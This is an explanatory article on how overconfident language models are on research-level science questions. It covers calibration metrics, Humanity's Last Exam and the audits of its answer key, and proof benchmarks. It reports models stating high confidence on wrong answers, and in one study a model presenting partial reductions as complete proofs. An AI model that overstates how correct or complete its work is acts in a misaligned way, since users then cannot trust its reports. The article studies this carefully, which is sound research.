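# Overconfident wrong answers by language models on research-level science questions

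## Confident errors and how calibration is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give wrong answers to expert-level science questions in the same assured tone as right ones, or with a figure such as "95% confident". Researchers call this overconfidence. To measure it, they collect many answers from a model, mark each one right or wrong, and compare the share of right answers with the model's expressed confidence. However, researchers use "confidence" in several senses, and the usual scores measure different things.

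In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved spaces, and stated the probability that it would solve each one. Over 87 problems, those probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model produced nine. It had put its chances at a little over one half for 42 of the problems, and it solved two of them. It repeatedly found a plausible way to reduce a conjecture to something easier and then treated the reduction as a full proof. The model picked the problems itself, so they had not been selected to expose its weaknesses. If the 87 outcomes were independent, the chance of nine or fewer successes at the stated probabilities would be about 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>. Some of the solved problems came in linked groups, so independence is doubtful and the exponent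 means little, but the gap between 54 and nine is large enough to show overconfidence without a significance test.

Those figures were forecasts about attempts. In most studies, the model instead estimates how likely an answer already written is to be right, and "stated confidence" below means that estimate.

### Three things called confidence

Stated confidence is a number that a model gives when asked. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions whose instructions ask the model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. A second language model compares the answer with the reference answer and records the confidence score. The grading instructions say to enter 100 if the response contains no score, so a model that leaves it out is counted as fully certain. Other studies use coarser scales. *VIALS*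 (2026), a test on images from the life sciences, asks models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and compares accuracy at ratings of 3 or below with accuracy at 4 or above. It reports severe miscalibration, but computing a gap in percentage points from these ratings requires first deciding what percentage each one stands for.

The probability that a model assigns to its words is a different quantity, which can be measured without prompting the model for its confidence. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one) and then selects one. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D can serve as confidence in the four answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's plots of these probabilities for GPT-4. They matched the share of right answers well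 after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but less well after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred responses. The probabilities are harder to interpret for free-form answers because they apply to the exact text rather than to the claim it expresses. For example, the model divides its probability between "1.5" and "3/2", although they are the same answer.

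Most readers judge a chatbot's confidence by its prose, especially by whether it hedges. Kalai and his co-authors asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. One placed it at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, another at Harvard in 2005, and the third at MIT in 2007, each with a different, specific title. The dissertation dates from 2001, and no model gave the right title or year. The excerpts they print contain no hedges such as "perhaps". But nobody asked the models to state their confidence as a number, and it would be a mistake to infer one from the unhedged prose, because they might have written 30% if asked.

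Researchers have tried to convert hedges such as "I think" into confidence scores, with mixed success. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a case in which its own conversion goes wrong. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the right option on an everyday question about how to bring on a sneeze, but wrote that it was "not completely confident". This hedge dropped its score far below what its behaviour warranted, because the model kept giving the same correct answer when the researchers sampled it repeatedly. The study also shows a wrong answer that received a high score.

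When experts check a model's physics derivation or proposed reaction mechanism (the sequence of elementary steps by which reactants become products), they mostly have only prose to judge, because the task asked for a solution and not a probability. They can tell that a wrong derivation contains no warning, but not whether the model would have given it a 90% chance of being correct.

A confident error is a wrong answer given with high stated confidence or, where nobody asked for a number, without any hedge. Studies set different thresholds for "high". *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of tool-using models from six laboratories, sets the threshold at 80 on a scale of 0 to 100. By that standard, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) were confident errors, and only 15 had a stated confidence below 50. Raising the threshold to 95 could lower the count of confident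 errors, but it would not make the models more accurate.

### Calibration, with numbers

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. Kalai and his co-authors explain this with a weather forecaster, following the statistician A. P. Dawid. A loose requirement is that the forecaster's average probability of rain should match the share of rainy days. A forecaster can meet it by giving probabilities that are much too high on half the days and much too low on the other half. Dawid's stricter requirement, from 1982, applies to each forecast value separately, so about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast should be rainy.

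For a language model, let $c_i$ be the stated confidence in answer $i$, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration in the strict sense means

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = t) = t$$

for every value $t$ that the model states. Real models miss this, and the root mean square (RMS) calibration error expresses by how much. Lee and Chowdhary (2025), in *AssertBench*, a test of whether models hold to a fact when the user contradicts it, give the procedure in full. They sort the answers by stated confidence and cut the sorted list into groups of 50. For each group $j$, containing $n_j$ of the $N$ answers, they take the average confidence $\bar c_j$ and the share of right answers $\bar y_j$, and then compute

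$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\,(\bar c_j - \bar y_j)^2}.$$

Zero is perfect. Because of the squaring, a few large gaps weigh more than many small ones.

The Brier score skips the grouping and compares each number with its own outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Here too lower is better.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 24 right, and it states 50% confidence on the other 40 and gets 16 right. In both groups 40% of the answers are right, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.5 and 0.1. The RMS calibration error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.5^2 + 0.4 \times 0.1^2} = \sqrt{0.154}$, or about 0.39. For the Brier score, each of the 24 right answers at 90% contributes $0.1^2$, each of the 36 wrong ones contributes $0.9^2$, and each of the 40 answers at 50% contributes $0.5^2$.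 The total is 39.4, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.394.

The RMS calibration error depends on how the answers are grouped. Lee and Chowdhary's groups of 50 would put ten of the 90% answers in with the 50% answers. If four of those ten were right, the error would be 0.38. With all 100 answers in a single group, it would be 0.34. Small differences in this error between papers that use different groupings are therefore meaningless.

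A second model that also got 40 of 100 questions right but stated 40% confidence every time would have an RMS calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, both better than the first model's. But its stated confidence couldn't help a scientist decide which of its answers to use, because it would be the same for every answer.

This second model lacks discrimination, the ability of stated confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

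$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones scores 1. The 40% model scores 0.5. The first model also scores 0.5, even though its confidence varies, because its 90% answers are right no more often than its 50% answers. A third model also gets 40 right, but it assigns 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one, so it scores 1.

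| Stated confidence (100 answers, 40 right) | RMS calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Wrong answers at 80% or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for 60 answers, 50% for 40 | 0.39 | 0.394 | 0.5 | 36 |
| 40% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% when right, 80% when wrong | 0.62 | 0.388 | 1 | 60 |

The third model has by far the worst calibration and the most confident errors, but it is the most useful of the three to anyone who has learned how its stated confidence relates to its accuracy. That user can discard every answer below 85% confidence and keep 40 right answers and no wrong ones. Relabelling the confidence scores can fix bad calibration when discrimination is good and there are enough marked answers to learn the correction from, but it can't create discrimination where there is none.

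The Brier score mixes the two properties. When all answers in a group share the same stated confidence, the score equals the squared RMS calibration error plus $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, where $\bar y$ is overall accuracy, minus a term that grows as accuracy differs more between groups. This gives $0.154 + 0.24 - 0 = 0.394$ for the first model and $0.388 + 0.24 - 0.24 = 0.388$ for the third. The scores are nearly equal even though the first model's stated confidence gives no information about which answers are correct, while the third's perfectly separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

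Real results fall between these extremes. The model in the conjecture study was severely overconfident, yet its AUROC was 0.714, meaning that about 71% of the time it gave a higher forecast to a problem it solved than to one it failed to solve. Several of its high forecasts were for problems with a structure it could exploit. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured discrimination for 33 models on MMLU, an older exam that covers many academic subjects at well below research level. Stated confidence best distinguished right answers from wrong ones in applied professional knowledge, and did so worst in formal reasoning and natural science. This pattern describes the models as a group, because there were too few questions to profile any single model reliably.

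### What calibration error does not count

Phan and colleagues treated high calibration error on HLE, above 70% for every model in their first results, as a sign of hallucination, the usual word for plausible falsehoods from a language model. Kalai and colleagues object that a model can have either one without the other. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, although everything it asserts is false, while a model that is always right and always states 0% has the maximum error. The Brier score has the same problem, with values of 0 and 1 in those two cases.

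The objection is sound, and the table above shows a milder form of it: all three models made sixty false statements, yet their calibration errors range from 0 to 0.62. Kalai and his co-authors add that a low confidence number beside a wrong answer helps only readers who heed it, and that in many uses the model would do better to withhold the answer. Calibration error is still the right measure of whether the number beside an answer can be taken at face value. Counting falsehoods requires the error rate, and counting confident errors requires the error rate above a stated confidence threshold.

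If a model states roughly the same confidence $c$ for every answer, its RMS calibration error is close to the distance between $c$ and its accuracy. For example, a model that usually states 90% confidence but is right 5% of the time has an error of about 0.85. On very hard exams, calibration error therefore mostly reflects how high the model's usual confidence is, and is a poor measure of whether that confidence changes with the difficulty of the question.

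Withholding an answer, for example by writing "I don't know", is abstention. Plain accuracy gives it no more credit than a wrong answer, which is the core of Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess. A fair report of abstention needs at least two figures, the share of questions that the model answered and its accuracy on those. Kalai and his co-authors propose folding them into one score with a confidence target $t$ that the question itself announces: one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention, and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. For a model whose true chance of being right is $p$, answering has the expected value

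$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.5$ the penalty is one point. If the first model in the table acted on its own numbers, it would answer the 60 questions at 90%, leave the other 40, and finish with 24 minus 36, or −12 points. The model that always states 40% would leave everything and finish with zero, ahead of a model with the same knowledge and more bravado.

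An exam of this kind can test calibration without asking the model for a numerical confidence, since the examiner can simply vary $t$ and check whether the model's abstentions change accordingly. Most evaluations don't do this. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, abstention earned no points, and no model abstained. This result cannot show whether the same models would have abstained if the scoring had favored it.

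### What "research-level" means

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) gives the most explicit working definition of a research-level question. Its questions typically require graduate-level expertise or knowledge of a very specific topic. They must be hard to answer with a quick web search, and each must have a short answer that specialists accept as the only correct one. One sample question describes a small oval bone embedded in the tail muscles of hummingbirds and asks how many paired tendons it supports. Another asks which two kinds of ring closure and which cycloaddition turn a chain-like starting molecule into the methyl ester of endiandric acid B. Some questions draw on the contributors' own laboratory experience, which a reviewer may be unable to confirm from the literature.

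"Research-level" therefore describes the knowledge a question requires, not the activity of doing research. HLE's reviewers had instructions to reject requests such as "Give a proof of...", because an automatic grader cannot mark them against a short reference answer. Phan and colleagues say that high accuracy on their exam would not on its own indicate an ability to do research. A response to a closed question can be marked quickly because the answer is already known, but nobody has the answer to an open conjecture, so the only way to discover that a confident proof is wrong is for someone competent to read through it and find the error.

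## Expert exams that record stated confidence

Closed questions are quick to mark, so HLE's organisers have been able to test more than 50 models since January 2025. In that time the best accuracy rose from under 10% to 54.8%. Calibration errors also fell, but by amounts that varied widely between models.

### How HLE's questions were chosen and graded

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and runs evaluations, built HLE. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and optional co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

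Before a human reviewer saw a question, several leading models of the time attempted it: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no images. An exact-answer question advanced only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could advance with one model right, since that model might have guessed. Phan and colleagues report that contributors logged over 70,000 attempts and that about 13,000 questions passed this screening. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve their questions, and organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set in a second round.

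After the release, the organisers removed errors that readers had reported. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, and deleted those whose answers were easy to find online. They finalised the exam at 2,500 questions in April 2025.

Only part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is natural science. Mathematics supplies about 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, physics 9% and chemistry 7%, and the rest range from engineering to Biblical Hebrew. Phan and colleagues report accuracy by subject, but they report calibration error only for the whole exam and its text-only part. The calibration figures are therefore evidence about expert questions in general, and a model could be better or worse calibrated in chemistry than they suggest.

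OpenAI's language model o3-mini judges the answers. It may accept small numerical differences, but it is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the reference. If the reference is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error, and experts dispute an estimated 15.4% of the public reference answers.

Under these rules, a model that writes only "I don't know" is recorded as wrong and fully certain, because the judge marks a response without a final answer as wrong and a missing confidence score counts as 100. Adding "Confidence: 0%" would fix the model's calibration, but the response would still score no better than a wrong guess.

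### Scores from launch to November 2026

At launch, every model tested had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80%. On the text-only part of the final set of questions, Phan and colleagues report a calibration error of 73% for DeepSeek-R1 and an accuracy of 13.4% for o3-mini. By August 2025, the best accuracy on their leaderboard was 25.32%, with a calibration error of 50%. On 24 November 2026, the top-ranked model had an accuracy of 54.80% and a calibration error of 39%.

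On the November leaderboard, all 26 models with accuracy below 13% have calibration errors of at least 69%. Among models with accuracy above 30%, the 11 with a reported calibration error range from 20% to 57%. In early 2025 every model had a calibration error above 70%, but now only weak or old models do.

Models with similar accuracy can have very different calibration errors. On the November leaderboard of Phan and colleagues, the second-ranked model had an accuracy of 46.50% and a calibration error of 20%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 46.44% and a calibration error of 51%. In August 2025, one model had an accuracy of 20.32% and a calibration error of 34%, while another had an accuracy of 21.64% and a calibration error of 72%.

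Some of the rise in accuracy may come from memorisation, because the questions have been public since early 2025 and models may have been trained on them. The organisers keep a private set of questions to detect this, but the leaderboard does not include results on it. Memorised answers given with high confidence also lower a model's calibration error, so memorisation would make both accuracy and calibration look better than they are.

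### How confident the models must have been

The leaderboard omits average stated confidence, but the published figures put limits on it. Let $A$ be accuracy, $E$ the RMS calibration error and $C$ the average stated confidence, all as fractions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, over groups of answers, is $C - A$. A root mean square is never smaller than the size of the plain average, so

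$$|C-A| = \left|\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\,(\bar c_j-\bar y_j)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\,(\bar c_j-\bar y_j)^2} \;=\; E,$$

and therefore $C \le A + E$. Average confidence reaches this ceiling only if the model is overconfident by the same amount in every group.

A lower bound on average confidence $C$ requires assuming that confidence is at least as high as accuracy in every group. Each gap between the two then lies between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than the gap itself. Since the average squared gap is $E^2$, the average gap is at least $E^2$, which gives $C \ge A + E^2$. The assumption almost has to hold for a model that gets 3% of its answers right, but it is only plausible for one that gets half of them right.

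The table applies both limits to scores from the launch paper and from later lists by Phan and colleagues (August 2025, May 2026 and November 2026).

| Model | Scores published | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | early 2025 | 2.7% | 89% | 82–92% |
| o1 | early 2025 | 8.0% | 83% | 77–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | early 2025 | 8.5% | 73% | 62–82% |
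| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (text only) | August 2025 | 14.0% | 78% | 75–92% |
| Kimi K2.5 | May 2026 | 24.4% | 67% | 69–91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2% | 47% | 58–83% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38% | 59–82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51% | 72–97% |
| Second-ranked model | November 2026 | 46.5% | 20% | 51–67% |
| Top-ranked model | November 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 70–94% |

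Calibration error can fall because a model is right more often or because it states less confidence. If a model states 94% confidence on every question, its calibration error is 89% when 5% of its answers are right and 39% when 55% are right. The top-ranked model's figures are compatible with stated confidence that stayed at 94% while accuracy rose, but also with an average confidence near 70%. The leaderboard does not show which is closer to the truth.

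The evidence is clearer for the second-ranked model, whose average confidence was at most about 67%, well under the launch-era level. If it had stated 90% on average, its error would have been at least 43.5%. The margin beside its accuracy, ±2.00 points, is what one would expect from about 2,400 answers rather than 2,500, so some answers may be missing from its score. Even if a hundred missing answers had all been wrong at 100% confidence, its error with them included would have been only about 28%.

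Newer versions do not always state lower confidence. DeepSeek's updated R1 was more than five percentage points more accurate than the original, but its calibration error rose from 73% to 78%. Its average confidence probably rose more than its accuracy, although the two ranges in the table overlap.

A model with a calibration error of 20% can still give many confident wrong answers. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on 775 of 1,000 questions and gets 465 of those right, then states 0% on the other 225 and gets them all wrong. Its accuracy is 46.5% and its calibration error is about 18%, slightly lower than the second-ranked model's. But it stated 80% confidence on 310 of its 535 wrong answers. The leaderboard does not publish that count for any model.

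Low confidence also does the user little good if the model answers anyway. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a confidence target of 50% means each wrong answer loses one point. If both models answered everything, the top-ranked model would earn about 10 points per 100 questions and the second-ranked model would lose 7. The second-ranked model could score higher by skipping the questions it is least likely to get right, but only if its stated confidence is lower on those questions.

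### The effect of choosing questions that models failed

A serious objection to reading HLE's calibration errors as overconfidence is that selecting questions models get wrong can make even a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. If an examiner builds an exam from the 200 it missed, the model will still state 80% confidence but get nothing right. It will look overconfident by 80 percentage points, even though its confidence was accurate on the original 1,000 questions.

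This distortion arises when examiners pick questions by outcome, because they then use information that the model did not have when it answered. Difficulty alone does not cause it, since a calibrated model can state lower confidence on obscure topics. HLE selected questions by outcome, and contributors could also try again. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to change the question, for example by adding answer choices, to reduce lucky successes.

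The size of the effect depends on whether a model misses the same questions again. If each of the 200 misses had been bad luck on a question that the model usually gets right, it would score about 80% on a second attempt and the overconfidence would disappear. This did not happen with the models used to filter HLE's questions. In a fresh run on the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute these few successes to randomness in the models' answers. Because most misses were repeated, the objection applies almost fully to these four models.

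HLE's counts limit how much the selection of missed questions can explain, though. A calibrated model that states 90% confidence gets nine answers right for every miss, so 13,000 misses at 90% would take 130,000 attempts. Contributors logged a little over 70,000 attempts. With that many, a calibrated model's average confidence on the 13,000 misses could be at most about 81%. To reach 81%, GPT-4o would have had to solve essentially every question that o1 or any other model solved. Its average stated confidence on the finished exam was between 82% and 92%.

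In a more realistic case, GPT-4o would have solved half of the attempts and stated the same confidence on all of them. If it were calibrated, that confidence would be 50%, and selection could produce about 50 points of apparent overconfidence. The observed gap was 79 to 89 points. Reviewers may have preferred questions on which GPT-4o was unusually confident, but they were judging quality, and nothing suggests a preference strong enough to explain the difference. So selection probably accounts for a good part of the launch results for the filtering models, and real overconfidence for the rest.

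Grok 2, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini appear in the launch table but took no part in the filtering. Their calibration errors average 80.5%, against 86% for the four filtering models in the table. They were also about three points more accurate on average, which explains over half of the difference, so having been a filter model added little. This only partly answers the objection, because models of the same period make many of the same mistakes, and o3-mini even comes from the same company as o1, one of the filtering models.

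How overconfident a later model appears on the exam depends on how many misses it shares with the models used to filter the questions. For example, a new calibrated model might also state 80% confidence on the same 1,000 questions and get 800 right. The exam contains only the 200 questions that the old model missed, so the new model's score depends on how many of its own 200 misses are among them.

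| New model's misses among the 200 | Accuracy on the exam | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (no more than chance) | 80% | 0 points |
| 100 | 50% | 30 points |
| 200 (the same misses) | 0% | 80 points |

HLE was built from questions that earlier models missed. The strongest models of 2026 get about half of them right, but the exam still has unusually many questions with a tempting wrong answer, and new models will get some of those wrong too. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was overconfident on HLE by roughly 26 to 51 points on average, but the middle row of the table shows that 30 points can appear without any real overconfidence. HLE alone therefore cannot show how overconfident the model would be on unfiltered expert questions.

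Comparisons between later models are safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the model ranked second in November 2026 answered the same filtered questions and got nearly the same share right, but their calibration errors differ by 31 points. Selection could explain this gap only if Gemini were much better on unfiltered questions and happened to miss more of the same questions as the old models. It is much more likely that the second-ranked model's stated confidence was better suited to hard questions.

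### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

HLE-Rolling is a version of the exam that the organisers keep correcting. They announced a new release on 17 September 2026, after a year of internal checks and comments from outside experts. Phan and colleagues explain on the leaderboard that they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their held-out set. The leaderboard lists no separate accuracy or calibration results for HLE-Rolling.

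Removing faulty questions should bring measured overconfidence closer to its true value, but replacing easy questions lowers accuracy. If the organisers judged a question easy because current models solved it, the selection effect applies again to those models. If a model states 90% confidence on every question and gets 1,250 of 2,500 right, its accuracy is 50% and its calibration error is 40%. Replacing 250 of the questions it got right with new ones, of which it solves 50, lowers its accuracy to 42% and raises its calibration error to 48%, although the model is the same. Comparisons of calibration errors on HLE-Rolling with the older series need to allow for this.

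HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 HLE questions, followed on 22 September 2026. Its listed results include accuracy but not calibration error. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy at 80.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon at 71.3%.

At 80.2% accuracy, a model that stated 100% confidence on every question would have a calibration error of only about 20%. Stating 100% every time gave an error of more than 90% when accuracy was 5%. A low calibration error on HLE-Diamond would therefore be weak evidence that the strongest models have become more cautious. A better measure would be how many of the 198 wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more.

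### Proof tasks that no model had to fail

*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the selection problem because its theorems were chosen without checking whether models failed to prove them. It contains 398 theorems from 138 papers accepted at STOC and COLT 2026, two conferences in theoretical computer science. A language model picked the main theorems of each paper, which cover topics such as differential privacy, optimisation and learning theory. For each task, the model being tested gets a theorem and the definitions needed to understand it, and must write a complete proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Where a theorem named the paper's own algorithm, the researchers rewrote it to say only that such an algorithm exists, so that the model has to design one.

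The models could consult a fixed offline library of earlier papers. In a separate run for calibration, each model stated its confidence while writing the proof. Three copies of GPT-5.5 then judged each proof, which was accepted if at least two voted for it. The table gives the results, with the same ceiling on average confidence as before. "High", "xhigh" and "max" are settings for how much reasoning a model does.

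| Model and setting | Proofs accepted | RMS calibration error | Ceiling on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 18.1% | 10.8% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 15.6% | 4.3% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 12.1% | 11.7% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 10.8% | 19.1% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 10.1% | 17.3% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, xhigh | 2.3% | 2.0% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 2.0% | 1.7% | 4% |
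| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 1.8% | 2.5% | 4% |

These errors are far smaller than those of the launch models on HLE, although success rates were low on both exams. The absence of a filter explains only part of the difference. A filter lowers a model's accuracy at a given confidence, but the models here also stated low confidence, at most 30% on average. GPT-5.4 Pro's average on HLE was probably at least 59%. This comparison is loose because GPT-5.4 Pro is a different model from GPT-5.5, and an HLE question needs a short answer rather than a proof. Still, the results here show that recent models can state low confidence on research-level work.

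Opus 4.8 has the smallest errors, but Yang and colleagues caution that this does not show it can identify its rare accepted proofs. It may simply have given every proof a very low chance of acceptance. Its stated confidence, which averaged at most about 4%, supports this reading. Its errors are also no larger than random variation would produce. The researchers computed the error over groups of about 40 proofs. Even for a perfectly calibrated model with a 2% acceptance rate, the rate in a group of that size would typically differ from 2% by about two points. For GPT-5.6 Sol at the xhigh setting, random variation would produce an error of five or six points, more than the 4.3% observed, so its error at that setting is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.5's errors of 17% and 19% are well beyond what random variation would produce.

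The direction of those errors is less certain than on HLE, because RMS calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The judge may also have made mistakes. One of the researchers read ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct, which is reassuring about false acceptances. But that check didn't cover rejected proofs, and any sound proof among them would make a model look more overconfident than it was.

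The model in the geometric-analysis study succeeded about as often as GPT-5.5 did here, but its forecasts averaged 61.7%. It chose its own problems and made each forecast before attempting the problem, whereas GPT-5.5 was given its theorems and stated its confidence while writing the proof. Either difference could explain some of the contrast, as could the choice of model.

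## Expert audits of the exams' answer keys

HLE's accuracy and calibration figures depend on its answer key, the reference answers the judge uses to mark each response. When the key is wrong, a right answer stated with 90% confidence is counted as a confident error. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HLE's physics questions. Two observers see the same four stars from different frames of reference, and the question asks for the ratio of $1-\cos\theta_{14}$ to $1-\cos\theta_{34}$, where each $\theta$ is the angle between two of the stars. The key gave $-\sqrt{2}$, but a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither quantity can be negative, nor can their ratio. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct answer, $2-\sqrt{2}$, and was marked wrong.

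### What a faulty key does to measured calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 50 of them and gets 45 right, and it states 50% on the other 50 and gets 25 right. It is perfectly calibrated. Now let one reference answer in five be wrong, in both groups alike, and assume that the model never happens to match a wrong one. The examiner will count 36 and 20 right answers instead of 45 and 25. The gaps between confidence and accuracy become 18 and 10 points, and the RMS calibration error rises from zero to

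$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.18^2 + 0.5 \times 0.10^2} \approx 0.146.$$

The count of confident errors is distorted more. With a confidence threshold of 80%, the model made five such errors, but the examiner records 14 because nine correct answers are marked wrong.

A second model states 90% on every question and gets only ten right. The same faulty key costs it two marks.

| Model | Measure | Sound key | One answer in five wrong |
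|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, 70 right | Accuracy | 70% | 56% |
| | RMS calibration error | 0 | 15% |
| | Wrong answers at 80% or higher | 5 | 14 |
| Overconfident, 10 right | Accuracy | 10% | 8% |
| | RMS calibration error | 80% | 82% |
| | Wrong answers at 80% or higher | 90 | 92 |

If a share $q$ of the reference answers is wrong, regardless of whether the model is right, the measured score of a model with true accuracy $a$ falls by $qa$. Faulty keys therefore lower the scores of good models much more than those of bad ones.

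Errors in the answer key explain little of the overconfidence recorded at the launch of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and an average stated confidence of at least 82%. Even if the 15.4% of reference answers that experts dispute were all wrong, and GPT-4o had answered all of those questions correctly, its true accuracy would be only about 18%, which is 64 points below its stated confidence.

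HLE's filter also made faulty keys more common, because an exact-answer question with a wrong reference answer passes unless a model makes the same mistake as the contributor. If 3% of the 70,000 logged attempts had a wrong reference answer, about 2,100 would have passed, or 16% of the 13,000 questions that got through. This calculation is only an illustration, because contributors could try a question several times, but it shows how the filter can turn a low error rate among submissions into a high one in the exam. Human review was the remaining safeguard, but Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to verify a contributor's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes.

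### FutureHouse's audit of chemistry and biology

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, published an audit titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong*. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked the reference answers to HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research, using its own literature agent, Crow, and independent subject experts. Peer-reviewed work directly contradicted about 30% of the answers, or roughly 96 questions, and supported about 50%. The verdict on the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the contradicted group as "incorrect or misleading", a weaker claim than that they are all wrong.

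A conflict with a published paper is good evidence against a reference answer but doesn't prove it wrong. Papers can be wrong, and some HLE questions draw on laboratory experience that nobody has published. Crow is also built on language models, so it could make the same mistakes as the models tested on the exam, although the human experts reduce this risk somewhat.

HLE's organisers responded with their own review. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with 18% of the reference answers in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, compared with the 15.4% they estimate for the whole public set. The rate is 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count an answer as disputed, so part of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 30% may come from how much dissent each group required. The organisers accepted that the answer key needed continuing correction and introduced HLE-Rolling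 for that purpose.

Neither set of figures includes the number of models that answered correctly where the key was wrong. Finding that number requires correcting the key and regrading the models' answers.

### HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the whole exam. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its reference answer and its rationale separately. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, which helped flag questions where their answers persistently differed from the key. Internal reviewers then passed 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes. In the second stage, two independent expert teams proposed repairs to faulty questions, and a final group of experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed undecided, for example because experts could not agree or a solution needed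 unusual assumptions.

One medical question described a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements, and the key wrongly placed the damage in the reticular formation. The corrected answer is the midbrain, where the nerve's nucleus lies. A chemistry question gave molecular masses for a protein and a lipid that could not add up to the stated total, so it had no consistent solution until the experts changed the numbers.

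Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the rationale, which does not affect scores. For the comparison below, Zhai and colleagues counted a question as revised only if its statement or reference answer had changed. All scores are for text-only questions and are averaged over five attempts.

| Model | Accuracy, revised questions | Calibration error, revised questions | Accuracy, full set | Calibration error, full set |
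|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% → 48.9% | 74% → 45% | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% → 50.2% | 59% → 27% | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40% → 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% → 52.5% | 63% → 28% | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45% → 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% → 48.2% | 70% → 39% | 30.0% → 38.8% | 55% → 46% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 14.2% → 48.5% | 79% → 44% | 30.0% → 38.2% | 66% → 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% → 47.5% | 70% → 28% | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56% → 46% |
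| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8.3% → 43.1% | 83% → 47% | 19.9% → 29.0% | 73% → 63% |

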